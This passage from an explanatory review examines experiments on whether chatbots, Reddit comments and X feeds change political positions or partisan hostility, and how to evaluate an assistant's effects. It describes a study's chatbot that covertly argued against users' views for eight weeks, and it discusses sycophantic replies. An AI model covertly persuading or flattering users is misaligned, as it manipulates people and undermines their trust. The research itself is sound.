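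The blunt chatbot's users became less extreme and apparently also colder toward their opponents, so an evaluator can't infer from a change in position whether warmth rose or fell. The result is still compatible with the policy account of partisan dislike, because an unpleasant conversation could easily outweigh the small rise in warmth that the account predicts.

A more recent experiment complicates the part of the account about manner. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 469 Americans exchange arguments with a chatbot, either in an adversarial debate or in a collaborative discussion. Another 58 wrote essays on their own. In half of the chatbot conditions, participants defended their own view, and in the other half they argued against it. The researchers measured how differently participants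 regarded people who agreed with them on the issue and people who disagreed.

When participants defended their own view, as Hruschka and Appel's participants also did, the gap between how they regarded the two sides shrank by 0.34 standard deviations after debates with the chatbot and 0.27 after discussions, which was not a significant difference. When they had to argue against their own view, discussions reduced the gap by more than debates did (*d* = 0.26).

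Zhu and colleagues had roughly 120 people per style, so they could have missed a modest advantage for the collaborative chatbot, but probably not one as large as 0.55. The gap could also have shrunk because people cooled toward their own side. Or the two studies may have varied different things. A debate can be adversarial and still courteous, whereas Hruschka and Appel had told their blunt chatbot to avoid sounding open to the other view. If that is the explanation, being dismissed is what makes people colder, and a chatbot could disagree with them very firmly without doing much harm.

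None of these experiments fully separates the effect of considerate listening from the effect of hearing counterarguments. Doing so would require adding a fourth chatbot to Hruschka and Appel's design that listens considerately to people's political views but never argues against them. If it raised warmth as much as the existing listening chatbot did, the counterarguments would have contributed nothing to that increase. If it raised warmth less, hearing a good case for the other side would matter too. Such a chatbot could be close to sycophantic, so the experiment would also need to check whether it made people more extreme.

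## Experiments that set out to reduce hostility

In October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, Argyle and colleagues ran the gun policy experiment, in which GPT-3 suggested kinder wording to one person in each pair without arguing for any position. People accepted about two-thirds of its 2,742 suggestions. The accepted messages were more polite and acknowledged the partner's view more often, but they covered the same topics as the originals. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did. They also scored about 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, and about 6 points higher in the longest conversations.

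Participants' views on gun policy shifted slightly in all the chats, but no more with the writing aid than without it. The researchers had predicted this and found it reassuring, because they wanted people to respect each other without being steered toward a position. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, the improvements had disappeared.

More recent experiments have made the chatbot itself the conversation partner, usually by having it speak for one of the parties.

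### Agreeing opponents and disagreeing allies

Kim and colleagues started from the idea that people expect opponents to disagree with them and allies to agree. People learn little from a conversation that goes as expected, so it should reduce polarization less than one that surprises them. This is hard to test with human partners because party and position usually go together, but a chatbot can claim either party and take either side.

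In the experiment, run in September 2025, GPT-4.1 condensed each participant's written position into one statement, which the participant could correct. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with the statement and how much they thought Democrats and Republicans would agree. The chatbot opened by stating which party's viewpoint it spoke from and whether it agreed, and the conversation lasted up to four exchanges. Afterwards, participants repeated all the ratings.

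The table shows differences from the comparison group, whose chatbot shared the participant's party and opinion. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level. A positive number in the last column means participants became firmer in the direction they already leaned.

| Chatbot | Affective polarization | Warmth toward own party | Warmth toward other party | Perceived distance from other party's position | Own position |
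|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent who agreed | −5.29* | −1.03* | +4.27* | −11.30* | +1.05 |
| Ally who disagreed | −3.12* | −2.28* | +0.86 | −2.18* | −1.37 |
| Opponent who disagreed | −3.02* | −0.74 | +2.28* | −1.36 | −0.71 |

Affective polarization fell in all three rows, but only the agreeing opponent clearly reduced hostility. The disagreeing ally mainly cooled participants toward their own party. The reduction in hostility was larger among Democrats (5.7 points) than among Republicans (2.7 points).

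The results for the disagreeing chatbots are harder to interpret. They were so polite that 46% of the people who talked with a disagreeing ally, and 37% of those who talked with a disagreeing opponent, didn't think the chatbot mostly disagreed with them. Among people who did recognise the chatbot's stance, the disagreeing opponent raised warmth toward the other party by only 0.7 points, which was not significant. (Selecting people by what they noticed undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, so this figure is only a rough guide.)

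The researchers also told the disagreeing chatbots to correct the belief that each party is uniform and the two are far apart, so the effects of disagreement and of correcting stereotypes can't be separated in those two rows. The agreeing chatbots had no such instruction, which makes the result for the agreeing opponent easier to interpret. That result is also less vulnerable to demand effects than most, because all participants talked about politics with a chatbot that spoke for a party and would have had trouble guessing which group the researchers expected to become less hostile.

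### Whether positions really stayed still

None of the average effects on participants' own positions was significant. The 95% confidence intervals ran from −3.0 to 0.3 points for the disagreeing ally and from −0.5 to 2.6 for the agreeing opponent, which makes a large effect unlikely. But every group discussed politics, so the comparison could not detect a shift that was the same size in all four conversations.

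The averages also hide shifts in opinion on particular issues. On issues other than the economy, the disagreeing ally moved participants 2.8 points away from their original leaning. On the economy, the agreeing opponent strengthened participants' original leaning by 3.6 points. Both results come from exploratory analyses and need to be replicated, but they are a reason not to conclude that such conversations leave opinions unchanged on every issue.

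Participants' beliefs about the parties changed much more than their own positions did. After talking with an opponent that agreed with them, they placed the other party about 11 points closer to themselves on the issue. Kim and colleagues did not compare these beliefs with where the parties' supporters actually stood, so the change could have made the beliefs more accurate or less. If a Republican chatbot agrees with Ruth that the country should admit more immigrants, she may conclude that most Republicans do. Participants seem to have had doubts about the agreeing opponent, since they rated it below the midpoint for how accurately it represented its party.

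At least four weeks later, 1,627 people answered a follow-up survey that the researchers presented as an unrelated study. The effect of talking with an agreeing opponent on warmth toward the other party had shrunk from 4.3 points to 0.5 (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). Only one effect remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. People who had talked with a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as 3.9 points further from their position than the comparison group did. They apparently remembered that their party was less united than they had thought, but they no longer felt measurably cooler toward it.

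### A chatbot that speaks for a typical opponent

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach, telling the chatbot to answer as a typical supporter of the other party and asking participants to find out what that side thinks. Across five studies with 3,960 American partisans, they examined whether people would accept such a conversation, how it affected their feelings and whether it influenced a real choice.

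The largest effect came from an experiment with 679 Democrats. For ten minutes, they either asked a "Republican" chatbot about environmental policy, debated with another chatbot whether cats or dogs are better, or played the arcade game Space Invaders. Afterwards, their average warmth toward Republicans was 29.2 in the policy group, 17.0 in the pet debate group and 17.1 in the game group. The pet debate did no better than the game, so chatting with an AI evidently doesn't raise warmth by itself.

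The 12-point gap is more than twice the average effect on warmth in Voelkel and colleagues' megastudy, and it may overstate the conversation's effect. People asked to rate Republicans just after interviewing a Republican chatbot can easily guess what the researchers hope to see, while people who argued about cats can't. The groups were also uneven, with 198 people in the Republican chatbot group and 244 in the pet debate. This could be chance, but the researchers excluded people who repeatedly switched browser tabs during the activity, and those who disliked talking to a "Republican" may have been more likely to switch tabs.

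In another study, 500 Democrats and Republicans rated the other party before and after talking with a chatbot that represented it. Warmth rose by about 5 points among Democrats and 3.5 among Republicans. The study had no control group, so the rise could partly reflect demand effects or answering the question twice.

The researchers then tested how long the warmth lasted. They assigned 1,104 Democrats to spend five minutes with either the Republican chatbot or the pet debate. Immediately afterwards, the Republican chatbot group was 9.8 points warmer toward Republicans than the pet debate group (*d* = 0.46). A week later, the difference was 1.0 point (*d* = 0.05), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 2.5.

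Some of the effect may have survived. Comparing averages is not ideal because so many people gave ratings near zero, and a rank-order analysis found that about a fifth of the effect remained. When Lira Luttges and colleagues pooled this follow-up with a similar one from the Space Invaders experiment, they found a *d* of 0.12, concentrated among the more extreme partisans. The pooled analysis was exploratory, however, and even if its result is right, nearly all of the conversation's effect was gone within seven days.

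### A choice with a cost

Warmth ratings have no consequences for the person giving them, so one of the five studies had participants choose between two activities and then do the one they chose. After five minutes with either an outgroup chatbot discussing immigration or the pet debate, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans could talk for three minutes with a real supporter of the other party or spend three minutes writing about their own death.

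In the outgroup chatbot group, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% in the pet debate group (odds ratio 1.33, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.71). This choice is better evidence of the chatbot's effect on behavior than a survey answer would be. The increase was clearer among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference between the parties was not statistically significant.

People can become more willing to talk with opponents without becoming less hostile to them. Participants who had just practised discussing immigration may have felt better prepared, or may have wanted to find out whether a real opponent would say what the chatbot had said. Ruth could be eager to talk with a Republican because she has thought of a good argument to use against him.

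Another of the studies used the same unpleasant alternative, contemplating death, to measure how much people wanted to avoid the other side. On average, participants equated three minutes with a human opponent with 9.7 minutes of contemplating death, and three minutes with an AI opponent with 5.1 minutes. The medians were much closer, at 3.4 minutes for the human and 3.0 for the AI. Most people therefore seem to have only slightly preferred the AI, while a minority strongly disliked the idea of talking with a human opponent. Chatbots might be most useful for reaching that minority.

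### The missing measure of opinion

Lira Luttges and colleagues did not test whether the conversations changed participants' own positions. They asked about participants' environmental attitudes in only one of the five studies, to check how well each party understood the other. Those questions concerned consumer values, such as whether people care that the products they buy are harmless to the environment, so they would have been a poor measure of views on policy.

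This omission matters because the chatbots spent five or ten minutes explaining one side's case. A Democrat who hears a reasonable-sounding Republican describe how regulation can eliminate jobs may feel warmer toward Republicans, agree with them more, or both. The results are consistent with both "only her warmth" and "both" in Ruth's table. An evaluator who wanted an assistant to reduce hostility without influencing anyone's politics couldn't tell from these studies whether the chatbots did that.

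### Arguing for your own side or against it

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) recorded both opinion change and outgroup hostility in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, a newer version of their paper on debates and discussions with a chatbot. The 469 participants argued for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling, and the chatbot, GPT-5.1, always took the opposite side.

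People who defended their own view therefore heard the case against it, while people who played devil's advocate heard the chatbot defend their real view. Defending one's own view reduced affective polarization more than playing devil's advocate did. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and research on classroom debates suggests that playing devil's advocate opens minds. The table also includes a comparison with a small group who defended their own view in an essay, without a chatbot. In every comparison, the people who defended their own view against the chatbot changed more.

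| Comparison | Gap in feelings between the two sides | Movement toward the opposing position |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for own view vs. against it, both with the chatbot | *d* = 0.21, p = 0.008 | *d* = 0.20, p = 0.021 |
| Arguing for own view with the chatbot vs. in an essay | *d* = 0.33, p = 0.058 | *d* = 0.43, p = 0.017 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. By that standard, arguing for one's own side reduced both kinds of polarization more than arguing against it. The chatbot reduced the gap in feelings more than the essay did, but that difference was just short of significant. The comparison also relies on a very small sample, since only 58 people wrote essays of either kind.

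None of these p-values is adjusted for the many tests Zhu and colleagues ran. Doubling the two values in the top row to account for two outcomes would give 0.016 and 0.042, so those results would remain significant after a mild correction but not a strict one. About 17% of the people told to argue against their own view didn't do it, which probably reduced the measured difference between the two groups.

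Participants came back two weeks later for a second session on a different issue. The gap in feelings had returned, but participants were now asked about people who disagreed with them on the new issue, so it is unclear whether their feelings toward the original opponents had also reverted. Their opinions on three other issues they had not discussed did not change. In a possible sign of harm, people who defended their own view against the chatbot became less supportive of democratic norms than essay writers did (*d* = 0.35, p = 0.024). Because 44% of participants had begun with the highest possible score, a decline was easier to detect than an improvement.

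Participants' positions changed in this experiment but not, on average, in the earlier one by Kim and colleagues. One likely reason is that the chatbots in this experiment argued much harder. Conversations with GPT-5.1 lasted a median of 16 minutes and included several rounds of argument and reply. The chatbots in the earlier experiment wrote short messages, and many participants didn't notice that the chatbots disagreed with them.

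### Whether one change causes the other

Positions and feelings both changed after these arguments. People may have felt warmer because they had been persuaded, as the policy account of partisan dislike predicts, or the conversation may have changed their positions and feelings separately. The policy account could also explain why participants warmed to the other party after its chatbot agreed with them.

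When a treatment affects one outcome by way of another, the effect is called mediation. Mediation is a possibility for the 500 Democrats and Republicans who rated the other party before and after their conversation. Democrats underestimated how much Republicans care about the environment, guessing an average of 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5 when Republicans' own answers averaged 3.7. After the conversation, Democrats guessed more accurately and felt warmer toward Republicans, and those whose guesses improved more also tended to warm more (correlation 0.22). Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that correcting the false belief produced much of the increase in warmth.

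A standard mediation analysis uses two equations. Let $T$ be 1 for people who talk with the outgroup chatbot and 0 for the control group, $m$ the accuracy of a person's belief afterwards, and $w$ the person's warmth:

$$m = i_1 + aT + e_1$$

$$w = i_2 + c'T + bm + e_2$$

Here $a$ is the chatbot's effect on accuracy, and $b$ is how much warmth rises with each point of accuracy. Their product $ab$ is the part of the chatbot's effect on warmth that comes from changes in the accuracy of beliefs, and $c'$ is the rest. The constants $i_1$ and $i_2$ are starting levels, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the remaining differences between people.

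Randomly assigning who talked with the chatbot gives a fair estimate of $a$. It does not ensure a fair estimate of $b$, because how much participants learned was not randomized. Anything that makes a person both learn more and feel warmer toward the outgroup will inflate $b$.

Suppose half of the chatbot's users read its messages closely and half skim them. The close readers' accuracy improves by 20 points on a 100-point scale. They also warm by 8 points, but only because they notice the chatbot's friendly tone. The skimmers and the control group don't change. On average, the chatbot raises accuracy by 10 points and warmth by 4. The analysis would give $a = 10$, $b = 0.4$ and $ab = 4$, and so attribute the whole increase in warmth to corrected beliefs, even though an equally friendly chatbot that taught people nothing would have raised warmth just as much.

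Greater warmth could also have changed the guesses, since participants gave their new guesses and warmth ratings after the same conversation. If Ruth has come to like Republicans, she may give them more credit for caring about the environment. Because she underestimated them before, her more generous guess will look like greater accuracy.

This could also explain why the parties differed. Republicans warmed too, but their warming was unrelated to improvements in accuracy (correlation −0.01). Their initial guesses about Democrats were nearly right, so guessing more generously could not make them much more accurate. The near-zero correlation suggests that correcting beliefs was not the main reason Republicans warmed, but it is not conclusive, because random error in people's guesses can hide a real relationship.

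Lira Luttges and colleagues also had another AI model score the conversations. Outgroup chatbots scored far higher for contradicting stereotypes than the pet debate chatbots did (2.8 against 1.3 out of 5). But the scoring instructions assigned a 1 to any chatbot that didn't represent a social group, so the pet debate chatbots could hardly have scored higher. The gap mostly reflects the difference in topic, a party for one chatbot and pets for the other. The researchers acknowledge that they can't test mediation between the two groups for this reason.

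In the Space Invaders experiment, the model rated the Republican chatbot as slightly less empathetic than the pet debater, yet the Republican chatbot left people 12 points warmer toward Republicans. A pleasant manner is therefore unlikely to fully explain that effect. In the later studies, the researchers had told the outgroup chatbot to be warm, joke about itself and admit where its own side gets things wrong, so its manner could have contributed more.

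Zhu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate that changes in participants' positions could account for 15% of the advantage that arguing for one's own view had in narrowing the gap in feelings. If that is right, most of the advantage came from something other than persuasion, such as hearing a reasonable opponent. But the estimate depends on the same $b$, which randomization does not protect from confounding. It could be too high if open-minded participants both changed their positions more and felt better about the other side, or too low if the position question was a noisy measure of what people thought.

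### A design that would test it

To find out whether corrected beliefs cause warmth, researchers need to randomly assign both the corrections and the conversations. They could show a random half of participants accurate survey results about Republicans' environmental views before any chat.

| | Pet debate chatbot | Republican chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No survey results beforehand | A | B |
| Survey results beforehand | C | D |

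The difference in warmth between C and A shows whether accurate information raises warmth without a political conversation. The difference between B and A is the ordinary effect of the Republican chatbot. If the chatbot works mainly by correcting beliefs, the difference between D and C should be much smaller than the difference between B and A, because people in group D have little left to learn. If the two differences are equally large, the chatbot must work in some other way.

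The researchers would have to check that participants believed the survey results. They would also have to assume that reading the results doesn't change how people respond to the chatbot in other ways, for instance by making it seem more credible. These requirements are much weaker than assuming that people who learn more are otherwise like people who learn less.

The experiment would need to be large. Suppose the chatbot raises warmth by 4 points without the survey results and by 2 points with them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, ratings of the other party varied by about 11 points after adjustment for earlier answers. With that much variation, researchers would need about 970 people in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting that 2-point difference.

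Testing whether opinion change causes warmth toward the other party is harder still, because researchers can give people a fact in advance but not an opinion. They could compare two equally courteous chatbots, one that gives strong arguments for lower immigration and one that gives weak ones, with neither mentioning which party holds which view. If Democrats who heard the strong arguments changed their opinions more and also felt warmer toward Republicans than those who heard the weak ones, persuasion would be a plausible cause of the warmth.

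However, the expected effect is only about 1.2 points of warmth in the earlier example, where Ruth moved 12 points on immigration. Even after adjusting for earlier ratings, researchers would need roughly 1,350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if the two chatbots' effects on positions differed by less than 12 points.

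## Evidence from ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers recruited people and assigned them a political conversation. This is a good way to measure how a conversation affects the person having it. It doesn't show whether people would have such conversations unprompted, whether small effects add up over months, or what happens when politics comes up in passing, for example while someone is asking a chatbot about their mortgage.

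### Who has these conversations

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. For a whole population,

$$\text{average effect} = q \times e$$

where $q$ is the share of people who have the conversation and $e$ is its average effect on them. An experiment that assigns conversations sets $q$ close to 1 and estimates $e$.

Outside experiments, $q$ can be tiny. *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* news feature, describes a test in which Yale researchers ran Facebook advertisements offering people a dollar to chat with an AI about politics. The advertisements reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them reached a second turn. If the conversation moved those 73 by 10 points, the average effect on the 8,000 would be 0.09 points. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 midterms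 whose chatbot texted voters and got replies from only 1.7% of them.

The cost of reaching people also removes much of AI's price advantage. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter when the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

These figures are about chatbots that approach strangers. People who already use ChatGPT don't face that barrier, but they may not want to argue about politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million real conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. That share is low, given that Zu defined politics broadly enough to include questions about how a government benefit works. Most users in the political conversations wanted information,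 a draft or help with a document, and few stated an opinion. The conversations came from people who had agreed to their release or had shared them publicly, so the share among all users could be higher or lower.

The way people use chatbots also changes with events. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, Americans' political messages to chatbots became more opinionated, more emotional and more ideologically extreme, though not much more frequent. Messages from other countries showed no comparable change. A researcher who tracked American users that week without a control group could easily have attributed these changes to the chatbot.

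### How small effects add up

Suppose a weekly conversation shifts a rating by $e$ points, and a fraction $r$ of any shift survives to the following week. Just after the $n$th conversation, the total shift is

$$e\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = e\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

In Voelkel and colleagues' megastudy, about a third of the reduction in animosity remained after two weeks, which implies a weekly retention rate $r$ of about 0.58. If one conversation a week adds 1 point, the total reaches 2.3 points after eight weeks and never passes 2.4. If nothing faded, the total would be 8 points by then and would keep growing.

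The formula assumes that every conversation has the same effect. Later ones might have less effect because the user has heard the arguments before, or more because she has come to trust the chatbot. To find out, researchers have to follow people for weeks.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment of this kind with 3,160 participants and a preregistered analysis plan. The experiment randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups.

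| What participants used | Attitude shift (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| An ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |
| An ordinary chatbot only | Comparison group | Comparison group |

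One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert arguing. The large effect shows that people in this experiment could be persuaded about this policy, which helps in interpreting the small one.

The covert estimate is also fairly precise. If the groups were equal in size, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12, and adjusting for earlier answers would narrow it. Even the top of that range is a third of the open conversation's effect.

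Timing could account for part of the gap. The covert arguments were spread over eight weeks, so some of their effect may have faded by the end, whereas the open conversation came last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, around 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 shrank by the same proportion, it would be about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

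The 0.034 average covers everyone who had the covert chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. It would be the same if a tenth of them raised the policy and moved by 0.34 while the rest did not move, or if everyone raised it and moved by 0.034. Covert persuasion would be powerful but rare in the first case and weak in the second. Zu's users seldom discussed politics, so rarity could well explain much of the small average.

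Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for a policy people rarely bring up. But a covert chatbot would have many more chances to persuade users on a topic they raise every day, as the election result may have been in November 2024. The experiment also tested a chatbot that argued against its users. A sycophantic one might have different long-run effects, for instance if people talk about politics more often with a chatbot that agrees with them.

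### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Another approach is to study what people write in public. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. They scored each comment's political slant by comparing its words and phrases with those politicians used in Congress in 2021, and also scored its hostility and toxicity.

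They report that liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' comments more conservative, enough to move a typical author on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. They also report that hostility and toxicity fell. If both results hold, this is a large real-world case of opinions becoming more extreme while hostility declined.

Nobody assigned ChatGPT to Reddit users at random, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

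$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{launch year}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{previous year}}$$

The previous year's change stands in for what would have happened in the launch year without ChatGPT. Subtracting it removes the effect of anything that happens every winter, but not of anything that happened in only one of the two years.

The regression results in the paper's January 2026 version let readers separate the two changes. The table gives the results in thousandths of a point of slant, and negative numbers mean a move in the liberal direction. Frequent commenters are roughly the top tenth by number of comments.

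| Authors | Change in the previous year | Change in the launch year | Estimated effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal, frequent | +2.1 | −0.1 | −2.2 |
| Liberal, infrequent | +8.4 | +0.2 | −8.2 |
| Conservative, frequent | −2.2 | −0.3 | +1.9 |
| Conservative, infrequent | −7.3 | −0.1 | +7.2 |

In the launch year, slant hardly changed in any group. Almost all of the estimated effect comes from the previous year, when both sides drifted toward the centre. The claim that ChatGPT polarized the forum therefore depends on the assumption that both sides would have drifted toward the centre again without it.

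Regression toward the mean is a good reason to doubt that. Wang and colleagues classified authors as liberal or conservative from comments posted between June and December 2021, a period that overlaps the previous year's "before" months. An author who happened to use a few liberal phrases that autumn would be classified as liberal and then seem to drift back to the centre. That drift would be over by late 2022, so the launch year would show no change.

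This would also explain why the estimated effect is about four times as large among infrequent commenters, since chance has more influence on an average of a few comments. The researchers interpret this difference as a sign of ChatGPT's influence, because infrequent commenters' writing became longer and more machine-like after the release. Both explanations fit the difference, and the falsification tests address other causes, such as the 2022 midterm elections and platform-wide trends. Classifying commenters by what they posted well before either comparison period would test for regression directly.

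The researchers trace the polarization to replies. Comments that looked machine-written tended to side with the post they answered, which strengthened agreement among allies and softened disagreement between opponents. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy. But they measure slant by vocabulary, so a reply that repeats a post's phrases to dispute them would also score as leaning the post's way.

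The evidence for a fall in hostility is stronger in one respect, because hostility did drop in the launch year, by a similar amount in all four groups. After subtracting the previous year's change, the drop was about three times as large among frequent commenters as among infrequent ones. The frequent commenters showed the least sign of using ChatGPT, so it can't have caused most of their drop by rewriting their comments. The drop in toxicity was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one of the four groups.

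In the August 2026 version, Wang and colleagues report that civility improved even among comments they classed as human-written, and they suggest that the forum's norms had shifted. That is possible, but a midterm campaign also ended in November 2022, with no equivalent the year before, and people may have become calmer afterward.

### Polite words and hostile feelings

Even if ChatGPT made the forum politer, the forum's users may dislike each other as much as before. Suppose Ruth writes a furious reply to a Republican, asks ChatGPT to improve it and posts the result. The comment is civil, but she may be as angry as before. If a fifth of a forum's comments go through a tool that lowers their hostility score from 0.15 to 0.05, the forum's average falls by 0.02 even if nobody's feelings change.

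Expressed hostility is what a text conveys, and felt hostility is what the person who posted it feels toward the other side. Either can change without the other. Someone who has grown fond of her opponents may still swear at them out of habit. Contempt can also be polite. A reply such as "I realise this may be difficult for you to follow" contains no word likely to raise a toxicity score.

Wang and colleagues describe their result as a decline in affective polarization, but their hostility scores fell in replies to allies as well as opponents. If people became equally more civil to both, the gap in how they treated the two groups did not shrink, even in the text.

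Expressed hostility still matters because other people read it. In Argyle and colleagues' gun policy chats, people whose partners had the writing aid became more respectful of opponents. A politer forum could therefore make readers less hostile without changing the writers' feelings, so a full study would measure hostility in the text, the writer and the reader.

Researchers could separate the tool's effect on wording from its effect on the writers by giving a random half of a forum's members a writing assistant. They would score the friendliness of every member's unedited drafts and published comments, and privately ask all members how warmly they feel toward the other party's voters. A difference between draft and published comment would reflect the tool's style. If members with the assistant also wrote friendlier drafts or gave warmer ratings than the others, the writers themselves would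 probably have changed.

The same caution applies to Zu's finding about emotional language after the 2024 election. Those messages were the users' own words, written without an audience, so they may be closer to what people felt. But angrier users may have been more likely to start a conversation that week, which could have made the average message more heated even if no individual became angrier.

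### Two experiments on X

Social media researchers have run experiments in ordinary use for longer, and two on X (formerly Twitter) had contrasting results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid active American users to keep to either a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed or a feed of posts that X's algorithm selected. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues made a much narrower change. Their participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved those posts up or down the feed (Beckwith, *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*).

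| | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,965 | 1,256 |
| Period | About seven weeks in summer 2023 | Ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign |
| What changed | How X chose and ordered all posts | The position of hostile political posts |
| Political opinions | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative after switching the algorithm on | Not among the main results |
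| Feelings toward the other party | No detectable change in affective polarization | About 2 points warmer with fewer hostile posts, and about as much colder with more |

Gauthier and colleagues found the shift in opinion only among people who had previously used the chronological feed. Compared with those who stayed on it, people who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index combining party identification with affective polarization, the difference was −0.004 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03.

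Piccardi and colleagues found that warmth changed within ten days, so the researchers' suggestion that feelings about the parties are too rigid to change in a few weeks is hard to accept as a complete explanation. A more likely reason is that the two experiments changed different content. X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts, which gave them arguments and news from one side. It also replaced many posts by news organizations with posts by political activists and entertainers, so it may not have changed the total amount of partisan animosity people saw by much, whereas the browser extension changed that amount directly.

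This fits the pattern in the chatbot experiments, where arguments mostly changed people's positions and manner mostly changed their feelings. The evidence would be stronger if Piccardi and colleagues' main results included policy opinions, since people who saw fewer hostile posts might have changed their views too. The two studies also took place at different times, and hostile posts may have the most effect at the end of a presidential campaign.

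The effect on warmth was small and may have been brief. Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* quotes the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, who says such effects could fade or compound over time.

### How an assistant differs from a feed

These results do not necessarily apply to assistants, because a feed shows people posts they did not ask for, while an assistant mostly responds to what its user brings up. People therefore probably encounter much more political content incidentally on X than with a chatbot. This may be one reason why seven weeks of an algorithmic feed changed opinions more than eight weeks of a covert chatbot did.

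A social media feed shows users posts by actual political opponents. A sneering post by a Republican is evidence, though unrepresentative, of what Republicans are like. An assistant usually describes opponents secondhand, whether fairly or unfairly. It has no hostile posts to move down the page, so the nearest equivalent of Piccardi and colleagues' treatment would be to vary how the assistant describes the other side when a user asks about a political dispute.

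The audience also differs. People on social media write partly for their followers, and some of their hostility may be a performance for allies. Zu points out that a conversation with an assistant is normally private, which removes that incentive. Privacy also removes the chance that someone from the other side will object to an unfair description.

One finding from X probably does apply to assistants. Switching the algorithm on changed people's opinions, but switching it off for existing users had no detectable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that people whose algorithm was switched on had begun to follow conservative activists, and argue that users keep seeing such accounts after the algorithm is switched off. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could have similarly lasting effects, for example by leading a user to rely on particular news sources. If researchers turned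 off the memory feature for existing users and saw no change, they could not conclude that it had never influenced those users. They would also need to study people using the feature for the first time.

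## How to design an evaluation that keeps the two apart

Suppose a developer wants to know how its assistant affects Americans who discuss immigration with it. A randomized experiment could show whether the conversations change people's positions, their hostility toward the other party's voters, both or neither. The table describes one such experiment, with Ruth as a participant.

| Stage | What participants do |
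|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Answer questions about immigration policy and rate each party's voters |
| Conversation, by random assignment | Discuss immigration with the assistant, discuss immigration with a chatbot that takes no side, or discuss houseplants with the assistant |
| Straight afterwards | Answer the same questions again, then divide money with strangers |
| Four weeks later | Answer the same questions in what looks like an unrelated survey |

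### Choosing the outcomes

Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator publicly registers the two primary outcomes on which the conclusions will rest, here positions on immigration and hostility toward the other party's voters. Naming them in advance matters because the more outcomes a researcher tests, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. If a conversation affects none of ten unrelated outcomes, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

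The evaluator should also specify in the registration how they will score positions. The signed shift is suitable if they suspect the assistant of arguing for one side, and extremity is suitable if they suspect it of sycophancy.

Each outcome needs several questions so that random errors in the answers partly cancel out. For position, Ruth could rate her agreement with admitting more immigrants, making work visas easier to get, and spending less on border enforcement. For hostility, she could rate how warmly she feels toward "people who vote for the Republican Party", how much she likes them, and how honest and how selfish they are. Naming the group keeps the question about the same people both times. Social distance needs its own score because it is only weakly related to the other ratings. The evaluator could instead use the nine-item scale by Campos and Federico, but would need to report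 its parts separately.

Ruth also rates Democratic voters, and the evaluator reports those ratings separately. In the Space Invaders experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats' warmth toward their own side was almost uncorrelated with their warmth toward Republicans (0.01), so neither rating could have substituted for the other.

*The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) describes a study that collected the right data. Participants gave their position on a policy and rated their warmth toward people who agreed and people who disagreed with it, before the treatment, afterwards and at a follow-up. But the researchers used only the lower of each person's two warmth ratings, partly in case people changed which group they saw as their own. Suppose Ruth rates a policy's supporters 70 and its opponents 40, and a conversation changes these ratings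 to 35 and 60. Her lower rating falls from 40 to 35, so she seems more hostile, even though she feels 20 points warmer toward the opponents.

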